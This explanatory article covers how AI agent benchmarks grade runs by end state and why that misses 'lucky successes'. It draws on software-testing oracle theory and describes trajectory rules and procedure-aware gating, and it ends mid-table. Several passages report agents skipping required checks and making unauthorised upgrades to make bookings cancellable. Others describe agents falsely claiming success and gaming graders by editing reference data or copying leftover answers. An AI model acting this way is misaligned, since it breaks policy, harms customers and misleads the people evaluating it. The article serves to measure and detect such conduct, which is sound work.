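# The oracle problem in agent benchmarks, and metamorphic tests for lucky successes

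## What a test oracle is and how agent benchmarks grade

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a message or requests a tool call, the surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result, and then the model continues. The tools might look up a booking, edit a file or send a payment. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with automatic grading of each attempt. A task gives the agent a goal and a starting situation, such as a customer who wants a refund and a database of orders. A run is one attempt at a task, from start to finish.

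Each run produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool responses. It also produces an end state, which is the state of the database, files or application when the run is over. The grader is the program or model that judges the run, and in the best-known agent benchmarks it relies mainly on the end state.

This makes sense because two competent agents may do the same job in a different order, with different wording and a different number of look-ups, and a grader that ignores these differences will penalise neither. But an agent can also skip a check that the task required, or guess, and still leave the database exactly as a careful agent would have, so the grader passes both. Software testers have worked on related problems since the 1970s.

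### Test oracles and the oracle problem

A test oracle is whoever or whatever decides whether a system's behaviour is acceptable for a given test input. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to work that William Howden published in 1978. The oracle for a program that squares whole numbers is simple, because it only has to multiply the input by itself and compare the result with the program's output. Oracles are often much harder to obtain. The oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a system when no oracle exists or when using one takes too many resources.

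Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) is the classic account of programs that nobody can test in the ordinary way, by comparing the output with a known right answer, either because no oracle exists or because working out the right answer is too hard in practice. The paper describes three kinds of case. Some programs are written to find an answer that nobody has yet. Others produce so much output that checking all of it is impractical. In the third kind, the tester misunderstands what the program should do and so compares its output with the wrong standard.

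The vocabulary applies fairly directly to agents. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) treats a benchmark's task as the test case, the agent as the system under test and the grader as the test oracle. Weyuker's cases apply less evenly. Benchmark designers mostly avoid the first by choosing tasks whose answer they already know, such as a software bug that a developer has since fixed. The first case still applies to the trajectory, because no single trajectory is the right one. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe correctness for agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can have many different and equally acceptable responses. The length of trajectories is also a problem. They report that a long task's trajectory can exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language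 models process text.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 into four groups by where the oracle comes from. The largest group (317 publications) covers specified oracles, which check behaviour against a formal statement of what the system should do. One of their examples is a rule for a stack, a data store in which the last item in is the first out. The rule says that pushing an item onto a stack that is not full and then popping it off must leave the stack unchanged. Derived oracles (245) draw on something that already exists, such as documentation, other executions or an earlier version of the program. If a new version of a payroll program computes a different salary from the old one on the same input, and nobody meant to change the calculation, the tester has a possible fault to investigate. Implicit oracles (76) need no knowledge of the program's purpose, since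 a crash is a fault in almost any program. The remaining 56 publications deal with human oracles, which are needed when no automatic check is available and a person has to decide, for example, whether a generated report makes sense. This research tries to reduce that person's work.

### Soundness and completeness

An oracle can itself be wrong, and it can be wrong in two directions. Barr and colleagues define both. Let $w$ stand for everything that the tester did to the system in a test and everything the tester observed of it. An oracle $D$ assigns true (accept) or false (reject) to $w$, although it may have no verdict for some $w$. The ground truth $G$ is an imaginary oracle that covers every case and always gives the right answer. Then:

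- $D$ is sound if $D(w) \Rightarrow G(w)$, so that everything it accepts is correct.
- $D$ is complete if $G(w) \Rightarrow D(w)$, so that it accepts everything that is correct.

An unsound grader accepts some wrong outcomes (false passes), and an incomplete grader rejects some correct ones (false fails). Soundness or completeness alone is of little use, because a grader that fails every run is sound and one that passes every run is complete.

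Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, use the same two definitions. Their example of incompleteness is an oracle that expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, even though 1.3334 is more than precise enough for the application. They consider soundness rare in practice because an oracle may observe only some of a program's outputs and stored data, and so miss any fault that appears elsewhere.

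Suppose a grader uses only the end state $e(w)$ of an agent's run $w$, so that its verdict is $D(w) = d(e(w))$ for some rule $d$. If two runs $u$ and $v$ have the same end state, then $D(u) = D(v)$ whatever the rule is. If $u$ was acceptable and $v$ was not, the grader is wrong about one of them. It is unsound if it passes both and incomplete if it fails both. A stricter comparison of end states cannot fix this, so the grader has to use more of the run than its end state.

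Whether $v$ really was unacceptable depends on what the ground truth is about. If the question is only whether a customer's booking ended up in the right state, the end state settles it and both runs deserve to pass. If the question is whether the agent handled the request properly, the end state does not settle it, and it is easy to take a benchmark score as an answer to this question when the grader addressed only the other. It helps to keep the words apart. A false pass involves a wrong outcome. A lucky success is a run that reaches a correct end state through a process that would fail, or would be unacceptable, in closely similar cases. (The related term for ordinary programs is coincidental correctness.)

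### How three benchmarks grade

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, put the agent in the position of a customer service worker for a shop or an airline. The agent has a written policy, tools that read or change a database, and a customer to talk to, whom another language model plays. Each task also has a reference solution, hidden from the agent: a list of the database changes that a correct run makes. When the conversation ends, the grader takes a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it. It then resets the database and replays the reference actions, which yields the gold state, the end state that the reference solution produces. The two databases must be identical. Finally the grader searches the agent's messages for any strings that the task requires. The reward is

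$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where the first factor is 1 if the databases match, the second is 1 if all the strings are present, and each is otherwise 0.

In one of the retail tasks, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the return and the exchange can't both be done, the customer prefers whichever saves more money but wants to know how much each would save. A run passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle, with the refund going to the right card, and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent may look up anything, in any order, or nothing.

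Comparing the result with a single gold state works only if a task has one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the simulated customer's instructions for each task until they could find no ambiguity. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and rechecked the tasks it rarely or never passed. They also write that a reward of 1 might be necessary but not sufficient for a successful run, because the grader would not catch an agent that issued a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires.

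The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), only partly narrows that gap. It adds several criteria, including one that checks that the trajectory contains every action in the reference solution. But each task uses only some of the criteria, and the new telecom tasks use only assertions about the final state. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of agent trajectories, points out that outcome grading in τ²-Bench does not assess required confirmations, checks after an action or mandatory tool use. For example, an agent can still get full marks if it writes a sum straight into its reply when the rules require it to call the calculator tool.

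For programming tasks, the end state is code, and the grader runs it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers had already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and produces a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one is a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old code and passes with the developers' own fix. A median of 51 further tests per task check that existing features still work. To succeed, the patch must apply cleanly and pass every test.

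The grader never compares the agent's patch with the developers' patch, so an agent can solve the issue in its own way. However, the verdict covers only the behaviour that the tests exercise, and there may be little evidence about the issue itself. Only 40% of the tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. In the rest, a single test checks whether the issue is fixed. SWE-bench now has many variants. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified, which improves the reliability of the tasks, versions for other programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro, which has harder and longer tasks.

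AppWorld, introduced by Harsh Trivedi and colleagues in 2024, has 750 tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. The agent writes code that operates the applications. The grader then checks the final database against assertions handwritten for the task, as *ProST* (2025) describes. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), these tests cover unintended changes as well as task completion.

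*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to send Venmo payment requests to the coworkers who have not yet paid their share of a work dinner. The tests check the agent's answer, which database tables changed, and whether all earlier requests are still there and unedited. They also match each new request to the expected share by its receiver. Assertions of this kind can accept several valid end states, which a single gold state cannot. But they cover only what their author thought of, and in this task they miss a request that the agent sends twice.

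Some newer benchmarks grade the process. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in business software, each task has its own checks from six families, including the order of actions and forbidden actions. A run must pass all of its task's checks, so one that takes a forbidden action fails even if its end state is correct. However, a run can still pass after a faulty step if none of the task's checks cover it.

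### Scores over repeated runs

Because language models choose their words partly at random, the same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Two measures summarise a set of repeated runs. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It suits work in which a developer can generate several solutions, test them and throw away the bad ones. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") for work like customer service, where every run is somebody's actual request. It is the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. If an agent makes $n$ runs at a task and $c$ of them succeed, the estimates for that task are

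$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. The first expression counts the ways of picking $k$ runs that all succeeded, as a share of all the ways of picking $k$ runs.

Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the runs include a success, but pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

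### A running example: the cancelled booking

The following case is invented, on the pattern of τ-bench. An airline's policy tells the agent to look up a booking before cancelling it, and allows cancellation only if the customer booked within the past 24 hours or holds a business-class ticket. A customer gives a booking number and asks the agent to cancel. The agent calls the cancellation tool at once, without looking anything up, and tells the customer that the booking is cancelled. The tool does not enforce the rule. (τ-bench itself builds some policy rules into the tools and leaves others to the agent.)

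The ticket happens to be business class, so the cancellation is allowed. The reference solution looks up the booking and then cancels it, but the look-up doesn't change the database. The final database therefore matches the gold state, and the run passes.

| Fact | Does the grader read it? |
|---|---|
| The booking ends up cancelled | Yes, in the final database |
| The refund goes to the right card | Yes, in the final database |
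| No other booking has changed | Yes, in the final database |
| The agent's messages contain the required strings | Yes, though this task requires none |
| The agent never looked up the booking | No |
| Nothing the agent had read showed the ticket class or the booking date | No |
| What the agent would have done with a month-old economy ticket | No, and the trajectory does not contain it either |

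The careful run and the careless one are the $u$ and $v$ of the argument above. They have the same end state, so they get the same verdict. Repeating the task doesn't separate them, because every run of a τ-bench task starts from the same database and customer instructions, so the ticket is always business class. An agent that always cancels immediately, without looking up the booking, would score a pass^8 of 100% on this task.

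## Lucky success: correct results from faulty runs

An ordinary program can also succeed by luck, like the careless airline agent, when it runs a line that contains a bug and still prints the right answer. Testers call this coincidental correctness, a term that *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) traces to Timothy Budd's 1980 doctoral thesis. It makes a program look more reliable than it is, because an unrelated change to the code can later expose the bug. It also misleads debugging tools that locate a bug by comparing the code that failing and passing tests run.

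### How a fault stays hidden

A bug makes the output wrong only if three conditions hold. The test has to reach the faulty code. The faulty code then has to corrupt the program's state (testers say "infect"), so that some variable holds a different value than it would in a correct version. Finally, the error has to propagate, meaning it survives the rest of the computation and changes the output. Ammann and Offutt, who wrote a standard textbook on testing, later added that for a test to detect the bug, its oracle must check the part of the final state that is wrong.

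Coincidental correctness is weak if the test reaches the fault but the program's state stays correct. It is strong if the state becomes incorrect but the output is still right. The strong form is also called failed error propagation. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small function that should add 2 to its input but multiplies it by 3 instead. If the result is positive, the function then returns the remainder after dividing it by 4.

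| Input | After the faulty step (×3) | After the correct step (+2) | Faulty output | Correct output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Weak coincidental correctness |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 | Strong coincidental correctness |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 2 | The test fails |

With input 5 the state is badly wrong, but 15 and 7 leave the same remainder, so the error disappears. A tester who tried only 1 and 5 would have no reason to suspect a bug. Patel (2017), in *The Interlocutory Tool Box*, points out that the same kind of accident can weaken metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs of related inputs.

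### How often errors disappear

Abou Assi and colleagues measured this on Defects4J, a collection of 395 real bugs from six open-source Java projects, each with its fix and the project's own tests. For each bug, they added two checks to the code by hand. One recorded that a test had reached the bug, and the other compared the program's state with the state the fixed code would have produced. Across all six projects, 930 tests failed and 35,466 were strongly coincidentally correct, about 38 for every failed test.

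Most of those tests belong to one project, Closure Compiler, which rewrites JavaScript programs to make them smaller. Without it, the ratio is 7.2 to 1, which is probably a better guide to an ordinary project. About 30% of the tests that entered the method containing the bug were strongly coincidentally correct, whether or not Closure Compiler is included. The problem tended to be worse in tests that ran more of the program. An average test covers 9 methods in the project with the narrowest tests and 734 in Closure Compiler.

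Jahangirova and colleagues used the same collection and found what at first looks like the opposite. They took the 459 methods changed by the fixes for 386 of the bugs, and generated large test sets for 329 of those methods. They then ran the faulty and fixed versions of each method on the same inputs and compared the variables at matching points. In 139,010 of 258,372 executions, the fault changed something visible outside the method. In the rest, it did not change the state at all, so no error arose inside a method and then vanished.

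The result changed when they ran a whole program, Closure Compiler, on JavaScript files from popular projects. The files exercised 22 of the compiler's bugs in 528 executions, and in 60 of these (11.4%) the error disappeared before the final output. All 60 came from four bugs, and 41 from a single one, so the percentage is rough, but it is far above zero.

The two studies disagree less than their headline numbers suggest. Jahangirova and colleagues compared everything visible outside the method, which is a very thorough oracle. Abou Assi and colleagues relied on assertions written by the projects' developers, and their count does not separate errors that vanished from errors that remained in state that no assertion checked. Some of their 35,466 cases are probably the second kind. They also traced errors through nine faulty versions of two other programs. In all 464 coincidentally correct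 tests of those versions, the error was still present when the buggy method returned and disappeared only later.

An agent's run is more like a run of the whole compiler than a test of one method, because it involves a long chain of tool calls and the grader checks the final database. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend checking intermediate steps in system-level tests, which is probably good advice for agents too.

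### Squeeziness: measuring the lost information

An error can vanish only where the program maps different states to the same result. Squeeziness measures how much of this a program does. Patel, Hierons and Clark (2022), in *An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability*, define it as

$$\text{Sq}(I,O) = H(I) - H(O), \qquad H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

where $I$ is the state that enters a program, or a part of one, and $O$ is what comes out. $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity, in bits.

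If four of eight equally likely inner states lead to output A and the other four lead to output B, the states have an entropy of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits and the outputs an entropy of $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, so the squeeziness is 2 bits. If an error replaces the correct state with one of the other seven at random, it stays hidden with probability 3/7, or about 43%, because three of those seven lead to the same output as the correct state. If each state had its own output, the squeeziness would be zero and every such error would change the output. In an example from the paper, a function multiplies two dice rolls. The 36 possible rolls have 5.17 bits of entropy and the products have 4.04, so the squeeziness is 1.13 bits.

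Patel and colleagues divide the loss by $H(I)$ so they can compare programs whose inputs differ in entropy. This gives 2/3 in the eight-state case. They tested the normalised measure on 18 C programs by planting errors and counting how often an incorrect state still led to a correct output. The measure had a rank correlation of about 0.77 with that frequency. It can therefore help identify which programs are likely to hide errors, but not whether a particular passing test hid one.

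### From programs to agents

For an agent, the fault is a flawed way of working, such as cancelling bookings without looking them up. A run reaches the fault when the situation requires a look-up and the agent skips it. The state includes the database and what the agent has read and concluded so far. A mistake propagates if it reaches the end state, and the grader reveals the mistake if it checks that part of the end state.

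In the running example, the run reaches the fault, but the agent takes the same action a careful agent would have taken. This is the weak form if only the database counts as state. Suppose instead that the agent does look up the booking, but misreads a month-old date as yesterday's and cancels for that reason. The policy allows the cancellation anyway because the ticket is business class. This corresponds to the strong form, since the agent has drawn a false conclusion and the database is still correct.

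Squeeziness applies loosely to agents. Many trajectories lead to the same end state, and a pass or fail verdict gives at most one bit of information about the run. But agents differ from ordinary programs in ways that limit the analogy.

*Agents are partly random.* A bug in a deterministic program has the same effect every time on the same input. An agent may look up the booking in only seven runs out of ten, so its fault is a tendency to skip the lookup. The formula for squeeziness also assumes a deterministic program. If the agent adds randomness, the end states can vary for reasons unrelated to the starting state, and the difference $H(I) - H(O)$ no longer measures the information lost.

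*The fault has no fixed location.* Abou Assi and colleagues could place a check beside each bug because they had the developers' fix. There is no corrected version of a language model to compare with the faulty one, and many different trajectories are acceptable, so an evaluator has to infer the flaw from behaviour.

Agents can recover from their own errors. An agent may open the wrong booking, notice that the passenger's name does not match, and open the right one. In the terms of the model, an incorrect state failed to propagate, but the success was not lucky, because the agent checked its work and corrected it. Knowing that an error disappeared is usually enough for programs, but for agents the reason also matters.

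### What counts as a lucky success

To apply the earlier definition of a lucky success, an evaluator has to pin down what the agent's process was and which cases are closely similar. Let $c$ be the case at hand: the request, the rules and the facts in the environment. Let $p$ be the agent's procedure, which means how its actions depended on what it had learned by the time it took them. Let $N(c)$ be the set of closely similar cases, including $c$ itself. They have the same kind of request and the same rules, but the facts may differ in ways that the agent could expect to meet in the same job. A run is a lucky success if

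- its end state in $c$ is correct, and
- $N(c)$ contains a case in which $p$ would often produce a wrong end state or break a rule about the process, although a careful procedure open to the agent would not.

Without the comparison with a careful procedure, the definition would apply to every agent that sometimes fails, even though some cases are too hard for anyone. Including $c$ itself covers pure guesses, which would often fail if the agent tried the same case again, and runs that break a process rule while handling $c$, for example by issuing a return without the customer's confirmation.

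Someone still has to judge which cases are close enough to include in $N(c)$ and infer the agent's procedure from one trajectory. That trajectory is evidence of what the agent would do in other cases, but not proof. How much a lucky success matters then depends on how many bad cases $N(c)$ contains and how likely they are.

Other researchers use related terms. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contrast "lucky success" with reliable reasoning in *ClawTrack*. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses "corrupt success" for runs that earn full reward although a language model judge finds a breach of procedure, such as a missing required check. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) score programming runs largely on how orderly they are and how closely they resemble other passing runs of the same task, and call the low-scoring passes "Lucky Passes".

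A Lucky Pass in this sense is not always a lucky success. Of the 122 runs with this label, Sahoo and colleagues classed 41 as partial fixes that passed because the tests had gaps. If the fixes are incomplete, the outcomes are wrong and the passes are false. The researchers classed another 15 as "Divergent-but-Valid", meaning that the agent took a different but valid approach, and by that description those runs were not lucky.

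Variants of the cancelled booking show how lucky success differs from other problems:

- *A false pass.* The ticket is a month-old economy ticket, the agent cancels it, and a badly written grader accepts the result. The outcome itself is wrong.
- *An unrequested side effect.* The agent cancels the right booking after a proper look-up but also cancels the customer's return flight. The end state contains a change that nobody asked for, however careful the agent was about the first booking.
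- *A false claim of success.* The agent tells the customer that the booking is cancelled, but the database still shows it as active. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, defines such runs as failures, so they cannot overlap with successes of any kind.
- *Gaming the grader.* The agent works on whatever decides its score instead of the task, for example by editing the grader's copy of the correct database.

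Gaming can overlap with lucky success. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes models that appear to have a capability but have exploited the task or its environment. If an agent finds the expected answer in a leftover file and copies it, the end state is correct, but the procedure fails wherever the file is missing. The airline agent, by contrast, was trying to do the task, and its shortcut happened to suit the case. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. Among recent releases, it was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

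### Hard cases

The running example is a lucky success because nothing the agent had read ruled out an ineligible booking, such as a month-old economy ticket, and it would have cancelled that too. The success would not be lucky if the cancellation tool itself rejected ineligible bookings, because the same procedure would then leave the database correct in every similar case. The run would still be unacceptable, since the policy requires a look-up, but it would no longer be dangerous.

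A programming agent may edit the code, run the tests, see them fail and try again until they pass. Sahoo and colleagues place 42 of their Lucky Passes in a category of this kind, "Brute-Force Convergence". Such a run is not automatically lucky under the definition above. Each attempt meets a real check, and if the tests are good, the same procedure may well fix a similar bug, though slowly. The run is a lucky success if the agent was changing things blindly and hit on the answer just before its attempts ran out. The setting also matters, because repeated attempts are harmless on a private copy of the code but not when the agent is sending a payment.

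A correct result reached by an unusual but valid route is not a lucky success, even if the route barely resembles the reference solution. For example, a programming agent might fix a bug by removing the faulty function and calling an existing one that does the same job correctly. Whether a success is lucky depends on whether the approach would still work if the details changed, and the number of other agents that chose it is weak evidence about that.

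In the last case, the agent skips a check because it already knows the fact. Suppose the agent opened the customer's profile earlier in the conversation, and the profile listed the booking as business class. The agent then cancels the booking without a separate look-up. The run is sound even though the expected tool call is missing, because the profile would have shown an economy ticket if there had been one, and the agent could have acted differently. The run would not be sound if the agent had only the customer's word that the ticket was business class, because customers can be mistaken. Requiring one particular tool call is therefore too strict here. It is better to require that the agent obtained the fact from a reliable source before acting on it.

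### Does the process matter if the outcome is right?

A customer who wants a refund does not care how many look-ups the agent made. On this view, a good process matters only because it produces good results, and a bad process will produce bad ones if the benchmark has enough varied tasks. A designer who worries about careless cancellations should therefore add a task with a month-old economy ticket instead of a rule about look-ups.

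Process rules also wrongly fail agents that work in ways the designer did not foresee. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists brittleness to valid variations among the weaknesses of graders written as code. The guide also describes a flight-booking task in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. The model failed the evaluation as written but reached a better solution for the customer. For complex tasks, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools, since a model may take an unexpected but entirely correct path. More capable agents will probably find more such paths, so a rule written for weaker agents could penalise better ones.

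Much of this is right, and it counts heavily against grading an agent on its resemblance to a reference trajectory. But it does not follow that the end state of the tested case is enough. (Anthropic itself suggests grading the transcript as well, once tests of the outcome are in place.)

One reason is that benchmarks are small and some important cases are rare. Suppose that 2% of cancellation requests are ineligible. A set of 50 tasks drawn at random from real cancellation requests has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of containing no ineligible ones, and an agent that always cancels would then score 100%. Over 100,000 real cancellation requests, the same agent would wrongly cancel about 2,000 bookings. Deliberately writing an ineligible case is often the best test available, but the designer has to think of it, and ten hidden yes-or-no facts already give 1,024 combinations to consider. The trajectory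 shows which facts the agent never read, and therefore which variations are worth running.

This narrows the disagreement considerably. If a benchmark could run every closely similar case often enough, the end states alone would expose every procedure that tends to produce wrong ones. Process evidence is valuable mostly because no benchmark can do this. A smaller part of its value does not depend on end states. For example, an agent that reads other customers' records while searching for the right booking invades their privacy, even though the final database is the same as if it had not.

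Checking how an agent reached its result matters more when its actions are irreversible. Judging an agent only by its outcomes means waiting for bad ones, which is acceptable in a benchmark that resets its database after every attempt. Outside the benchmark, an airline cannot always restore a cancelled seat, and a user cannot recover a file after an agent deletes the only copy. Sahoo and colleagues similarly argue that agents that succeed by repeated trial and error may behave unpredictably when tests are expensive or actions cannot be undone.

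Lucky successes can also end up in training data. A standard way to train agents, as *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it, is to generate several runs per task, keep those that succeed and train the model to imitate them. If success means only a correct end state, lucky successes are kept along with careful ones. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) proposes a stricter filter for programming agents. It uses the developers' own fix to work out what evidence an agent would need to arrive at an equivalent fix, such as which file is at fault and how the program behaves when it runs. A run enters the training set only if its steps uncovered enough of that evidence and its patch passes the tests.

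Some evidence suggests that this kind of filtering helps. Wu and colleagues collected about 20,000 trajectories, had a language model score each step for relevance to the goal, efficiency, use of information and checking of results, and trained models of three sizes on the best-scoring runs. These models gained 10 to 19 points in pass@3 over models trained on randomly sampled runs. Because the score combines several qualities, the gain does not show how much harm the lucky successes did by themselves.

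A related experiment found less cause for worry about lucky successes. Some agents write themselves lessons after each run and read them before the next. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether such lessons pass on outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time. In 256 invented tasks, a scripted run used either the more reliable or the less reliable of two tools, and the experimenter assigned its success or failure. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run.

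Across 11 models, those given a lesson written after a chance failure of the better tool chose the worse tool in 11.6% of the next runs, compared with 0.4% for those given an irrelevant note. Lessons written after a lucky success of the worse tool had an effect close to zero. This is only partly reassuring, because the models that read the lessons also had a log of how often each tool had worked, which a model trained on passing runs does not get.

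## Partial oracles: rules that every acceptable run must obey

An evaluator can catch some lucky successes by checking for properties that every acceptable run must have, such as a look-up before each cancellation. This check is a partial oracle, and it doesn't require knowing what a perfect trajectory looks like. A run that fails the check contains an error, but a run that passes may still contain errors the check doesn't cover.

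In the earlier notation, let $P_1, \dots, P_n$ be properties with $G(w) \Rightarrow P_i(w)$ for each $i$, so every run the ground truth accepts has all of them. The oracle $D = P_1 \wedge \dots \wedge P_n$ is complete, because it never rejects a correct run, but it is usually unsound. Adding another necessary property can let $D$ catch more incorrect runs without rejecting correct ones. But with agents it is easy to add a property that only looks necessary, which produces false fails.

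### How much a partial oracle catches

The output of a sorting program must be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list always passes this check, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. A second check, that the output is as long as the input, eliminates that program but not one that returns 1, 2, 3 and so on to the right length. If the second check instead requires the output to contain exactly the items of the input, each the same number of times, only the correctly sorted list passes both checks. Sorting is unusual in that two simple properties guarantee correctness. For most programs, the tester has to find out how much the available checks catch.

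Just and Schweiggert measured this in *Automating Unit and Integration Testing with Partial Oracles*, using part of a JPEG2000 image encoder. Each of their five checks ran it on a random image and on an altered copy, then compared the results. For example, swapping the image's rows and columns had to swap the output's rows and columns. They planted 1,977 ordinary errors, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and 206 errors of the kind programmers make when they join components, such as setting an image's height instead of its width.

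| Checks used | Ordinary errors caught | Integration errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest single check | 81% | 41% |
| Strongest single check | 91% | 73% |
| The two strongest together | 96% | 94% |
| All five | 96% | 97% |

The row-and-column check was the best at catching ordinary errors but caught only 58% of the integration errors. A check that works well on the individual parts of a system can miss many mistakes in how the parts fit together. Combining different checks largely solved this problem.

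These figures somewhat overstate how well the checks work. About 40% of the ordinary errors and 20% of the integration errors crashed the program, and every crash counted as a catch. Without the crashes, single checks caught roughly 69 to 85% of the ordinary errors and 26 to 67% of the integration errors. This part of the encoder also performs a linear transformation, which has strong mathematical properties to test. An airline's policy has no comparable properties, so rules for agents probably catch fewer errors.

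### A rule about the order of actions

For agents, the most useful properties concern the trajectory. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write them as logical formulas over the sequence of tool calls. The rule from the running example becomes

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel} \;\; \exists l \in \text{LookUp} : \;\; l \prec c \;\wedge\; \text{booking}(l) = \text{booking}(c).$$

Every cancellation $c$ must come after a look-up $l$ of the same booking. The careless run from the running example breaks this rule because it contains a cancellation but no look-ups.

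A slightly longer run shows why the formula needs both conditions. A customer asks the agent to cancel two business-class bookings, A and B.

| Step | Tool call | Evaluation of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up A | Nothing to check yet |
| 2 | Cancel A | Satisfied, because step 1 is an earlier look-up of A |
| 3 | Cancel B | Broken, because the only earlier look-up concerns A |
| 4 | Look up B | Comes too late to justify step 3 |

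The policy allows both cancellations, so the final database matches the gold state and the run passes. The run still breaks the rule because of step 3, though it would satisfy a looser rule requiring only that the agent look up each booking at some point.

A run without any cancellations satisfies the rule automatically. An agent that refuses every request would therefore never break it, so rules must supplement the end-state check rather than replace it. Even a crude outcome check would expose such an agent. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses one that compares only whether a task called for a database change with whether a change happened.

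The rule also ignores what the look-up returned. An agent could see that a ticket is economy class and a month old, and cancel it anyway. A stronger version requires the look-up to show a business-class ticket or a booking made within the past 24 hours. But this still accepts the agent that misread the date on a ticket that happened to be business class, because its tool calls are the same as a careful agent's.

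He et al. wrote 24 such rules for the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Without safeguards, four models completed 48% to 64% of these tasks, and broke at least one rule in 19% to 48% of the tasks they completed.

In one of them, a customer asked to cancel two reservations. The agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, looked up both, upgraded one to business class and then cancelled both. The upgrade made that reservation eligible for cancellation, a workaround that He and colleagues say the policy does not permit. The benchmark gave the agent full credit, even though it had also skipped a required check that no flight on either reservation had already been flown.

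The full credit is a little puzzling because the grader compares entire databases, and an unexpected upgrade would normally leave a difference, such as an extra charge. The reference solution may contain the same upgrade, in which case the benchmark's designers and He and colleagues read the policy differently. The skipped check may also have been harmless, because a look-up in this benchmark also returns the flight dates, and nobody can have already flown on a future flight. Still, the case shows that the grader cannot distinguish a booking that was already eligible from one that the agent made eligible during the run.

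### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Rules about tool calls do not cover what the agent tells the customer. *Beyond Task Completion*, by Hongliu Cao and colleagues at the travel-technology company Amadeus, introduces Procedure-Aware Evaluation, which covers both. It divides an agent's actions into reads, which retrieve information; writes, which change the database; and messages to the customer. It then compares these actions with the policy, the tool responses and each other, in four pairs. Each pair has an invariant, a condition that must hold throughout the run. The invariant's value is 1 if it holds and 0 if the agent breaks it even once.

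| Invariant | What it compares | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The policy and the agent's actions | The agent changes a trip's destination, which the policy forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | The policy and the agent's messages | The agent describes a 48-hour free cancellation window that does not exist |
| Data faithfulness | Tool responses and the agent's messages | The agent gives a departure time of 5 pm when the tool returned 11 pm |
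| Execution consistency | The agent's messages and its reads and writes | The customer agrees to a transfer to a human, and the agent never makes it |

The gating rule multiplies the benchmark's own verdict $U$ by these four values and two more:

$$U' = U \cdot I_{\text{compliance}} \cdot I_{\text{policy}} \cdot I_{\text{data}} \cdot I_{\text{execution}} \cdot I_{\text{intent}} \cdot I_{\text{questions}}.$$

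The last two factors record whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question or explained why not. A single breach makes $U'$ zero. A corrupt success has $U = 1$ and $U' = 0$.

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral Large 3 on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, with four runs per task. GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own, against the six conditions. It received the policy, the task's reference information and the full transcript.

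| Model and domain | Success rate | After gating | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | pass^4 after gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
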